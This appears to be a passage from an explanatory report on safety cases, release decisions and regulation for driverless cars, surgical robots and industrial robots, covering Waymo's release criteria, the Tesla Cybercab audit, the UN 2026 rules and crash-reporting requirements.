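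*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking component. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence, which is a lot of work for one component. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) report in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* that developers have also used it in healthcare and aerospace. It mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before release. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt it to systems that learn by trial and error in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. AMLAS is harder to apply to an end-to-end driving network, which may have no separate pedestrian detector whose bounding boxes developers could measure.

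Even a complete set of evidence leaves more doubt about a neural network than about conventional software. The shuttle's 3,000 trials, for example, cover only the clothes, postures and light that the testers chose. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse the causes of this uncertainty and propose additions to conventional assurance. They say that combining these additions may go some way towards reducing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems. Until developers close that gap, the rest of the design has to make up for it, for example with a scanner that does not rely on the network.

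### What the technical standards add

Four technical standards cover different parts of the case for an AI-driven road vehicle.

| Standard | What it adds | Shuttle example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Methods for preventing and controlling malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, stricter where the risk is higher | The brake controller fails | Harm when nothing has malfunctioned |
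| ISO 21448 | Methods for finding and reducing hazards that arise from the limits of the design or from foreseeable misuse | Low sun dazzles a working camera | How to build and check a neural network in detail |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements for AI components, including their data, training, testing and monitoring | The training images include too few children | Whether the whole vehicle and its operator are safe enough |
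| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole autonomous product, with long lists of topics to consider, independent assessment and indicators to track in service | The scanner stops the shuttle more often than the case predicts | A numerical pass mark for safety |

A developer needs more than one of these standards. Following ISO 26262 alone would not have caught the school-bus fault, in which the software worked as its engineers had written it. UL 4600 is the closest of the four to a standard for release, but it covers what a company's safety case should address, not how safe the vehicle has to be. Two companies could therefore both follow it and release cars with very different crash rates.

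### How Waymo decides

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method behind Waymo's safety case, which covers the vehicle and its computers, its driving behaviour, and operations such as remote assistance. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses before a release. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles.

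Five of the criteria concern how the car is likely to drive: collision avoidance, the predicted collision rate at each level of severity, traffic rules, needless stops, and behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A sixth concerns situations with a high potential for injury, including how quickly engineers are still finding new ones. The others cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, software bugs, unresolved risks and monitoring in service. Engineers rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, not the harm it has caused so far. This is sensible when harm is irreversible, because a bug that has only made a car clip a cone might also make it hit a child.

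Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the new version. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to lower a target once a version has missed it. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one number, so the final judgement is qualitative. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases and restricted cars already in service.

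As conditions of approval, the board decides which weather and roads the version may handle, how quickly it rolls out across the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how those miles are divided between cities. A version that has performed well in Phoenix might be allowed only a small number of miles in a rainier city.

Outsiders can read Waymo's criteria and methods, and can later compare its crash record with that of human drivers. But Favarò and colleagues leave the numerical targets out of their paper, although some other Waymo papers explain how the company sets some of them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a version passed easily, passed narrowly or was released despite missing a target.

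An audit fills some of this gap. Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed its safety-case policies, interviewed staff, and confirmed that the programme follows an industry guide and the international standard ISO 15026-2. This is evidence that Waymo has a sound procedure and uses it. By Waymo's account, the audit covered how the company manages and assesses its safety case, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether any particular version was safe enough.

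In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had also audited its remote assistance, with a site visit of several days, and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. The San Francisco power cut and the remote agent's mistake about a school bus followed within three months. The audit may have been accurate, since a programme can follow best practice and still have too few staff for a citywide power cut. But the safety case needs a measured limit, such as how many simultaneous requests the staff can answer within 30 seconds.

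The criterion on needless stops has a similar weakness if Waymo judges it by an average rate. The average is the same whether 300 cars get stuck on different days or all on one evening, but only the second closes a district to ambulances. A fleet operator should therefore set a separate limit on how many cars may be stuck at once.

### How safe is safe enough?

Kalra and Groves, whose model of the harm from waiting came up earlier, would release cars once they cause less harm overall than human drivers do. Koopman agrees that this is necessary but thinks the cars must also avoid shifting risk onto particular groups, avoid driving in ways that would count as negligent in a person, and have a safety margin that reflects how uncertain the prediction of their safety is.

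A fleet can pass the test of total harm but fail the test about particular groups. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over a certain distance and driverless cars would kill 60 over the same distance.

| Deaths over the same distance | Human drivers | Driverless cars everywhere | Driverless cars except near schools at school times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children on foot | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| Everyone else | 95 | 45 | 48 |
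| Total | 100 | 60 | 54 |

Koopman would not release driverless cars that saved 40 lives overall but tripled the number of children killed, because the children would bear an extra risk so that other people could be safer. Someone who counted only total deaths would release them.

The last column assumes that 12 of the 15 children die near schools at school times, where the cars drive 5% of their miles. If human drivers take over those miles, three children die there instead of 12. The total falls to 54, so keeping the cars away from schools at those times is better by both tests. A company that can choose where and when its cars drive can avoid much of the dispute, unless the extra deaths are spread evenly over the whole city. In that case, no restriction removes them without giving up most of the 40 lives saved.

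Waymo's record shows no such shift for pedestrians as a group, but its figures do not separate children from adults, and the school-bus cases concern children. The example suggests that a request like the Austin school district's, to keep the cars off the road at the start and end of the school day, deserves a separate calculation, whatever the overall crash rate.

Negligence is a separate matter from the number of deaths. Suppose six of the 60 deaths happen because a car detects a red light and drives through it. A person who did that could be prosecuted, and a good record over the previous 30 years would not be a defence. These six deaths add no more to the total than any other six, but they result from a specific defect that engineers can probably fix and that every car with the same software has. A release rule that ignores such defects would remove one reason to fix them.

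Uncertainty can change the decision to release a vehicle even when the best estimate of its safety is good. Waymo's estimated rate of fatal crashes is below the human rate, but the true rate could still be twice the human one. Waymo would therefore pass a test based on the best estimate but fail one that requires confidence that its vehicles are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Groves could answer that people would also die while the company waited for more miles of data. A company can compromise by matching the size of its fleet to the strength of its safety evidence.

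Favarò and colleagues call the choice between overall statistics and behaviour in single events a false one, and Waymo's criteria include both. This is reasonable, but without the targets, outsiders can't tell how much weight Waymo gives to each when they conflict. The public hasn't agreed on a standard either. Hawkins and colleagues cite a consultation by the UK's Law Commission in which none of three options won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. According to the York guidance, the engineers who judge a car's risk acceptable are usually not the people who bear it, so they should document and communicate the basis of their judgement.

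### What changes when harm is irreversible and shared

If an error could kill someone, a company cannot rely on complaints after release to find it. The safety case has to show that something else will catch the error first. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed the evidence they want for autonomous robots. This evidence includes explicit assumptions, tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent, proof that operators can intervene, and trials in restricted settings before wider use.

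The shuttle's risk of missing a person depends heavily on whether its sensors fail independently. If the cameras miss one person in 1,000 and the scanner fails once in 100 tries, both fail once in 100,000 encounters if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that low sun dazzles both, so that the scanner fails in half the cases where the cameras do. The shuttle then misses one person in 2,000, which is 50 times as many. The 300 scanner trials could not have revealed this, because the testers ran them in ordinary light with the cameras off. Counting the scanner's stops in service would not reveal it either, since neither sensor would detect the person. The developer would need another source of data, such as fixed cameras along the street.

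Hawkins and colleagues suggest using different teams or different specifications to make safeguards more independent. They also note that machine learning raises its own questions about diversity. Two networks from different teams may still fail on the same scene if the teams used the same training images.

A company can limit how far a fault spreads by expanding in stages, but only if it detects the fault before the next stage. Waymo gradually rolled out the software behind its school-bus fault, but this did little to contain the fault because most of the fleet already had the new version when the company found the first known case.

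Stages based on relevant encounters would work better than stages based on days. A company needs 3,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars improperly pass fewer than one school bus in 1,000. If the whole fleet meets 5,000 school buses a week, a tenth of it needs six weeks to reach that number. This is slow for a company that updates its software often, so it could first replay recorded bus encounters through the new version and then send cars with safety drivers to school routes. An update that cannot affect how the car treats buses could skip this step, but the company would have to prove that, because the school-bus fault arose from an unexpected interaction between two features.

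The company also needs a way to undo an update, called a rollback. If Waymo had gone back to the version before the August release when it found the school-bus fault, it would have removed the faulty interaction about six weeks before the corrected software began to reach the cars. But a rollback also brings back every fault that the newer version fixed, and the old software may not work with new maps or sensors. An unrehearsed rollback is therefore weak evidence in a safety case, so the company should keep one earlier version ready, test it against current maps, and list the restrictions it would need.

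Stopping the whole fleet at once can be dangerous too. If 4,000 cars stopped wherever they were, some would block ambulances or stand in fast lanes. It would be better to stop accepting new passengers, let cars finish their trips where the fault allows it, and send them to depots. For a surgical robot, the equivalent is to block new operations and let surgeons finish those in progress by hand. The company should also test whether the halt works when the mobile network is overloaded, since it may need to stop the fleet during a power cut or an earthquake.

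Waymo's field-safety criterion provides for suspending all or part of the service. Before release, a company should write down what would trigger a suspension, because under pressure it will find reasons to continue, as Cruise did for three weeks after its San Francisco accident. Some triggers should require only one event, such as a car moving with a person underneath it, while others can be counts, such as the shuttle's six scanner stops in 1,000 encounters. If a trigger is too sensitive, managers will learn to ignore it after repeated false alarms, so the company should first test it on past data to see how often it would have stopped the service.

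### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Making the document longer does not remove this confirmation bias. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. The shuttle's developer, for example, would search for lighting conditions in which the cameras fail rather than repeat trials in which they work.

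The standard example of a failed safety case is that of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork and missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept that they can fail in this way when a company adopts the document without the way of thinking behind it.

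Independent assessment is the usual remedy for bias in a safety case. At Waymo, certified safety experts who did not develop the release methods write the safety case, the method owners check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This is better than letting each team argue for its own work, but all these people work for the company that wants to release the car. An outside reviewer is not enough either, since the Nimrod inquiry also criticised that project's independent adviser. The reviewer needs access to raw results and the authority to delay a release, and a regulator could reasonably ask how often reviewers have used that authority.

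Another remedy is to record doubts in the safety case itself. The York guidance marks claims that need separate evidence that people can trust them, such as the claim that the list of hazards is complete. A recorded doubt is most useful when it includes the observation that would confirm it and the person who must then act. For the shuttle, the doubt would be about the low sun, the observation would be the count of scanner stops, and the person would be a named manager who can take the shuttle off the street. Field data then test the argument continuously, which is the best protection against a safety case that exists only on paper. This protection is weaker for rare, severe harm, because years may pass before the data contradict a wrong claim.

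There is little evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence for them as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown their benefit. British industries adopted them after disasters, usually along with other reforms, so a later fall in accidents would not show which change had helped. Good software could explain Waymo's low crash rate even if its safety case were poor, and its recalls do not prove that the safety case failed, because nobody knows how many faults the release process caught.

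Researchers could test parts of the method by planting known errors in a safety case, such as a wrong braking distance or an untested assumption about sunlight, and counting how many the reviewers find. A company could also publish its predicted crash rate before each major release, so that outsiders could compare it with the actual rate. Waymo already makes such predictions and checks them internally. If it published them and they proved accurate for several releases in a row, outsiders would have a much better reason to trust the next prediction.

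## What the law requires before release and after harm

The law determines what a company must prove before a machine enters service, what it must report afterwards, and who can take the machine out of service. Waymo, for example, must tell the US regulator within five days of learning that one of its cars was in a crash that sent someone to hospital, but it does not have to publish its predicted crash rate. These rules differ widely between cars, surgical robots and industrial robots.

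### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

In Europe, Japan and China, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new model, a system known as type approval. The United States uses self-certification, in which manufacturers certify that their cars comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA then investigates cars that appear not to comply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026), and it can order a recall.

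A recall cannot help anyone a fault has already killed, which is a reason to require approval before release when faults are common enough to show up in a test. An authority that stages 300 pedestrian encounters has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one encounter in 100. To have the same chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one in a million, it would need 3 million encounters, and only a fleet in service has that many.

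An approval can also go out of date when software is updated. The update that led to Waymo's school-bus recall reached cars that were already carrying passengers, so an authority that had approved the cars a few months earlier would have approved different software. Type approval therefore protects people from such faults only if it covers updates. But requiring approval for every update would delay updates that fix dangerous faults.

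Where harm is irreversible, the best arrangement is probably to combine checks before release with monitoring afterwards. An authority would first check that the car handles known dangers and that the company can find and stop a fault quickly. The company would then start with a small fleet and report warning signs before anyone gets hurt. No country yet requires all of this for driverless cars.

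### How a driverless car reaches US roads

The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none of them tests how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. A company that adds an ADS to an ordinary car and keeps the steering wheel and pedals needs no federal permission to run it without a driver, although some states require a permit.

A car without those controls may fail to meet standards written for human drivers, but its maker can ask for an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains the grounds, including that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Before granting an exemption, NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments and find that the exemption is in the public interest.

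The conditions NHTSA attached to an exemption used to stay fixed for the life of the vehicle. Since June 2025, NHTSA has been able to put the operating limits in a separate authorisation, which it can change as the technology develops or safety problems arise. For example, it might allow 50 shuttles to drive at up to 25 mph in one district, then add a second district after six months without a serious fault. A cautious company would stage its own release in a similar way, but here the regulator controls the stages. The statute has also long capped these exemptions at 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12 months, which limits how many vehicles a fault can affect.

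These controls apply only to cars that lack a required part. A company with 4,000 driverless cars that still have brake pedals faces no such limits, even if its software is worse. The rules made sense when manufacturers supplied only the equipment and a licensed human did the driving.

### The Cybercab audit

Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Amazon's Zoox applied for an exemption for its taxi without a steering wheel and received approval for limited commercial use in July 2026. Tesla did not apply for an exemption and told NHTSA that its Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every applicable standard. It began service in Austin with a small number of them on 3 September.

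NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. One question is how far Tesla relied on the view that some standards do not apply to the car, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A week later the agency sent 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. According to Rivers's *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026), one concerns the brake standard, FMVSS 135, which requires a foot control. In another, NHTSA asks whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got until 30 October, and marked its whole reply as confidential.

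Stan points out that Tesla is following the normal procedure by self-certifying. The dispute is over whether that procedure applies to a car without the controls that the standards describe. In 2026 NHTSA proposed adapting its standards on gear displays, windscreen wipers, defrosters, tyre labels and brakes to cars that no human can drive. In October it proposed dropping more requirements for manual controls and allowing special lights on driverless vehicles, according to Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*. The existing standards stay in force until NHTSA completes the changes.

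A missing brake pedal may therefore soon be lawful. It is also weak evidence of danger to pedestrians, because a car can brake without one. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certification, that would not be evidence that the Cybercab reliably stops for children. The timing of the audit is more worrying, because passengers were already riding in the cars when NHTSA began to ask how Tesla had certified them, and two months later the public still could not see the answer.

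### A planned federal standard for driving

On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would start work on performance requirements for the ADS itself. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to identify "behavioral competencies", each with a test, and to finish before the current presidential term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists the project at its earliest stage and gives October 2026 as the planned date for a first request for public comment. NHTSA does not appear to have issued that request by early December.

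US law requires a federal standard to be objective and practicable, so that a manufacturer can tell whether its car passes. This favours a fixed list of tests, which engineers can tune their software to pass. Changing the test cases each year makes such tuning harder, but a car's result may then depend on which cases are chosen, as may have happened in the University of Michigan's tests of Autoware.

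Even a fixed list of driving rules would improve on the present standards. It could require a car to stay behind a stopped school bus and out of a closed lane, and the manufacturer would have to certify that the car does both before selling it.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two legal texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. The draft on which NHTSA invited comments contained these main duties for a manufacturer:

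- Run a safety management system, meaning a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life.
- Submit a safety case.
- Show that its tests, and the tracks and simulators it uses for them, are good enough to support its claims.
- Monitor the vehicles in service.

François Guichard, who runs the secretariat of the UN working group on automated vehicles, explains the adopted rules in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Auditors must check the safety management system, vehicles must record data about automated driving, and manufacturers must report on performance in service. The evidence must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Deciding what counts as unreasonable takes a lot of judgement, so two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case.

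The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Britain and Japan. Countries that apply the regulation grant type approvals and accept each other's. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the rules take effect in January 2027.

The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. A country that votes for the regulation must begin its own process for turning it into national law, but the agreement does not guarantee that the process will succeed. The United States voted in favour, and its vote gave US companies no new duties.

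The text may be difficult to turn into a US standard because officials would have to judge whether a safety case is convincing, whereas they can measure a braking distance objectively. The United States could instead require companies to certify that they have a safety case and to hand it over on request. Investigators could then at least compare the company's predictions with what happened.

### Britain, California and China

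Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024, but the government does not expect the full system to operate until late 2027. A company will have to show that its vehicle is at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. The company will then be responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or to provide false information. Under such a law, prosecutors could have examined Cruise's first reports, which did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

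California requires companies to get permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and those that carry paying passengers need a second permit from the state's utilities commission. The DMV can suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the San Francisco accident. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, so dangerous behaviour is recorded even when nobody has crashed.

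In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would also require a safety case and regular reports on mileage, hard braking, system failures and cars stuck in the road. The reports would provide leading indicators and the mileage needed to turn them into rates.

China is preparing a mandatory national standard with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 than the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The draft was complete and awaiting approval by June 2026, according to 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). It includes standardised test scenarios and measures against excessive trust in the system. Meanwhile, cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen license driverless services under their own rules. A national standard would make the tests more uniform, but outsiders would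 still need crash and mileage data to judge the results.

### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

The main US source of crash data is NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order (SGO). It applies to companies NHTSA has named and covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current reporting deadlines, set by an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025.

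| What happened | ADS (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed a tow | 5 days | No report |
| Other damage expected to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
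| Near miss | No report | No report |

A vehicle can be in a reportable crash without touching anything. If a driverless car cuts in front of a van and the van swerves into a parked car, the company has to report the crash, but it doesn't have to report the incident if the van misses the parked car.

The company fills in a form with details such as the location, the vehicle's movement before the crash, the damage, the worst alleged injury, and a description of what happened. It must report even unverified allegations, and correct important details if it learns more.

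The amendment gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one. *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026) gives NHTSA's reasons for the change. Under the one-day deadline, companies had to keep staff available every weekend and holiday, yet the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contact NHTSA at once after a notable crash. The longer deadline probably does little harm, since the greater failure in the Cruise case was that the report was incomplete, not that it was late. The extra days still matter for a large fleet, because Waymo's cars drive nearly 3 million miles in five days.

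From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. If reports continued to arrive at the same rate, there was about one investigation for every 400 reports. Even at that rate, the follow-up is worthwhile if each recall repaired a fault shared by thousands of vehicles. But the agency's summary does not name the seven recalls, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies would have acted anyway.

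### What companies do not have to report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive. NHTSA says it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. But early warning also depends on these figures, because ten crashes in a month are alarming for a fleet of 20 cars and may be routine for one of 4,000.

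Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the description of the crash. NHTSA can still use these details to investigate, but without them outside researchers cannot see whether several crashes share a fault, so they cannot spot a pattern that the agency has missed. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that companies should rarely be able to withhold the details of a crash on a public road.

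Consumer Reports also objects that the duty to report a crash begins only when a company hears of it. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio, involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system, from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia from federal investigators a month afterwards. Ford was collecting data on how the system performed, but had not set up that programme to transmit crash data. A company that monitors its vehicles less closely can therefore have fewer crashes in the public record. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its vehicles to be required to find these crashes.

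Carmakers want to report fewer crashes. Their US trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), told NHTSA that a company's staff have to check every crash it hears about, including those that turn out not to be reportable. From 2018 to 2022, the industry sent the agency about 18,000 claims and notices a year under older rules. Roughly half of new US vehicles were available with Level 2 steering assistance by the 2025 model year, so this work will grow. The Alliance wants NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from its crash-reporting order, exclude minor damage, and count only crashes in which the automation was on in the five seconds before the crash.

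NHTSA estimates the total burden at 19,208 hours a year, about the working time of ten people. The Alliance says this estimate is too low, but even ten times as much would be modest for an industry that sells about 16 million vehicles a year in the United States. The Alliance has a stronger case on procedure, because an order that covers most new cars ought to go through the full public process for making a regulation.

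The five-second limit would leave out important crashes. In the simulator study described earlier, drivers took up to 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. A driver who takes control eight seconds before a crash may still be dealing with a situation that the software created. The present 30-second limit will include some crashes unrelated to automation, but investigators can discard those, whereas they cannot recover a crash that nobody reported.

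The Alliance also argues that the data are a poor basis for comparison because they lack mileage. This is true, and the obvious remedy is to add it. It would make sense to start with driverless fleets, because driverless taxi companies already know how far their cars drive, while manufacturers of privately owned cars may need permission or equipment to collect the figure.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and asked for approval to continue collecting the data for three more years. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, and in July it was still developing a proposal. The proposal will give both sides another chance to argue for changes. The Alliance wants a national database that replaces state and local reporting, which could prevent California from collecting its own data on hard braking and stuck cars.

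The order does not cover near misses or traffic violations, but a manufacturer may still have to report the fault behind them. If it decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days, whether or not anyone has crashed. The five days run from the decision, so a company can file long after it first finds a problem. Waymo filed its school-bus recall 79 days after it found the first known case.

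### Surgical robots

A surgical robot needs the FDA's permission before a company can sell it in the United States. Agler sets out four routes:

- **510(k) clearance:** the company shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
- **De Novo:** this is for a moderate-risk device with no equivalent. It creates a new category, and later devices can then use the first one for comparison.
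- **Premarket approval:** the company has to prove safety and effectiveness directly. This is the usual route for high-risk devices.
- **Humanitarian exemption:** this covers conditions that affect fewer than 8,000 US patients a year, if the probable benefit outweighs the risk.

A robot that removes gallbladders could not use the humanitarian route, because the operation is far too common. A robot like SRT-H, which chooses its own movements and then cuts, would differ so much from robots that a surgeon steers that 510(k) clearance would be hard to justify, unless its makers reached that design through a series of small changes. Its makers would also need permission for a clinical trial before the first operation on a patient.

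After release, a manufacturer usually needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety, while Waymo can send new driving software to its whole fleet without NHTSA's approval. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes, the tests each must pass, and the risks each could create.

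For example, the maker of a robot that moves the camera could get advance permission to retrain its software to recognise five more instruments, if the retrained software follows each one correctly in 98% of test images. The maker would need to apply again before letting the same software move scissors. Advance permission partly answers the surgeons who complain that regulators authorise a device only as it exists on the day of approval. It is less useful against unexpected interactions, because a plan can only include tests that somebody has thought of.

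After release, a manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries.

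The rule on malfunctions covers some near misses. If a robot closes its clip applier without a command and the surgeon pulls it away in time, the manufacturer probably has to report it. The rule is less clear for a robot that picks the wrong duct while every part works as designed. The manufacturer could argue that this was not a malfunction because the robot was within its stated error rate. The FDA should therefore define such errors as malfunctions before it allows autonomous cutting.

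In the EU, an independent organisation known as a notified body assesses higher-risk medical devices before sale. Manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days, a death or an unexpected serious decline in health within 10, and a serious threat to public health within 2. Serious incidents include those that might have led to serious harm. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Such a rise can be an early sign of serious harm, but a company can detect it only if it knows how often surgeons use the device.

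### Industrial robots and the AI Act

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". Wolny and colleagues take this to mean systems that continue to learn after sale. On that reading, a scanner that learns from the workers it sees in a factory would need the assessment, but a person detector whose network the developer froze after training would not, even if it misses more people.

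A system that changes in service needs extra checks because its earlier test results may no longer apply. A manufacturer might also change a frozen network by retraining it every month and sending the new version to 5,000 machines, and any new fault would reach them all together. The special category does not seem to cover these updates, although a large enough change may require a new assessment under other rules.

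A frozen person detector may still need assessment by a notified body if no harmonised standard covers it. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that manufacturers can follow to show that a product meets the law, in this case the EU's machinery law. The need for assessment also affects the detector's status under the EU's AI Act, which classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component and its product needs third-party assessment. Wolny and colleagues point out that the same detector could therefore be high-risk or not depending on whether the standards committees have finished a standard that covers it. They add that neither law contains an argument for why meeting its requirements makes a machine safe, and that machinery manufacturers rarely write safety cases.

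The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on data, records, human oversight and accuracy. Providers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. They only have to report events that have led to serious harm, so the Act is weaker on near misses than the EU's medical device rules. It mostly leaves cars to type-approval laws.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, these duties were to apply to AI in machines and medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest, and legislators have also discussed leaving machinery mainly to its own regulation. The Machinery Regulation starts to apply at least six months before these duties on any of these timetables.

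Industrial robots do not need federal approval in the United States. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, oversees employers, who must report a death within eight hours and an amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours. These are the shortest deadlines for any of the three kinds of machine, but they apply only after a severe injury. OSHA cannot order a robot's manufacturer to repair the same model in other factories.

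### Near misses and faults shared by many machines

| Sector | Evidence before release | Reportable event | Deadline | Public access | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, US | The maker certifies the equipment; some states require a permit | Crashes, and defects the maker has identified | 5 days or monthly; 5 working days for defects | Crash reports with some fields withheld, and recall filings | NHTSA can order a recall; states can suspend permits |
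| Surgical robots, US | FDA clearance or approval | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent | Reports in the MAUDE database | The FDA can order a recall |
| Surgical robots, EU | A notified body's assessment | Serious incidents, including some near misses | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a public health threat | Safety notices, but few incident reports | National authorities can restrict or withdraw a device |
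| Industrial robots, US | No federal approval | Deaths and severe injuries | 8 or 24 hours | Severe injury reports | OSHA can ask a court to stop work in imminent danger |
| Industrial robots, EU | The maker's own assessment or a notified body's | Machines that the maker considers a risk | Immediately | Alerts about dangerous products | National authorities can order a withdrawal or recall |

Only the two sets of medical rules require reports of near misses, yet driverless cars record near misses far better than operating rooms do. NHTSA rejected a near-miss reporting requirement in May 2026 because it would add to the burden on companies. That is a good reason not to require a report of every hard stop, which could mean thousands of forms a week.

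Paperwork is a poor reason not to require reports of a few dangerous kinds of event, such as passing a stopped school bus, entering a closed lane, or moving off after a collision before anyone has checked for people underneath. Waymo's closed-lane incidents last autumn would have required eleven forms. NHTSA could also ask how often vehicles encounter these situations, so that a rise in incidents from a growing fleet would not be mistaken for worse driving. Companies might interpret the categories narrowly, but the agency could check their counts against police notices and complaints from schools.

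When many machines share a fault, the rules rely heavily on the manufacturer. Carmakers must report a defect once they have identified it, device makers must tell the FDA about repairs that reduce a health risk, and the EU's machinery rules require a warning when the maker considers a product dangerous. In each case, the company that would pay for a recall makes the first judgement. This makes reports from outsiders valuable, such as the count of violations that Austin's school district made with its own cameras.

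US factories have the weakest protection. Suppose an update makes one model of mobile robot overlook crouching workers, and robots of that model nearly hit someone in six warehouses owned by different companies. None of the companies has to tell OSHA. If one of these robots then breaks a worker's leg in a seventh warehouse and the worker is admitted to hospital, that employer must report the injury within 24 hours, but the other six companies may never hear about it from the regulator. The manufacturer has good reason to warn them because it could be sued, but it can do so only if the companies have told it about the near misses.
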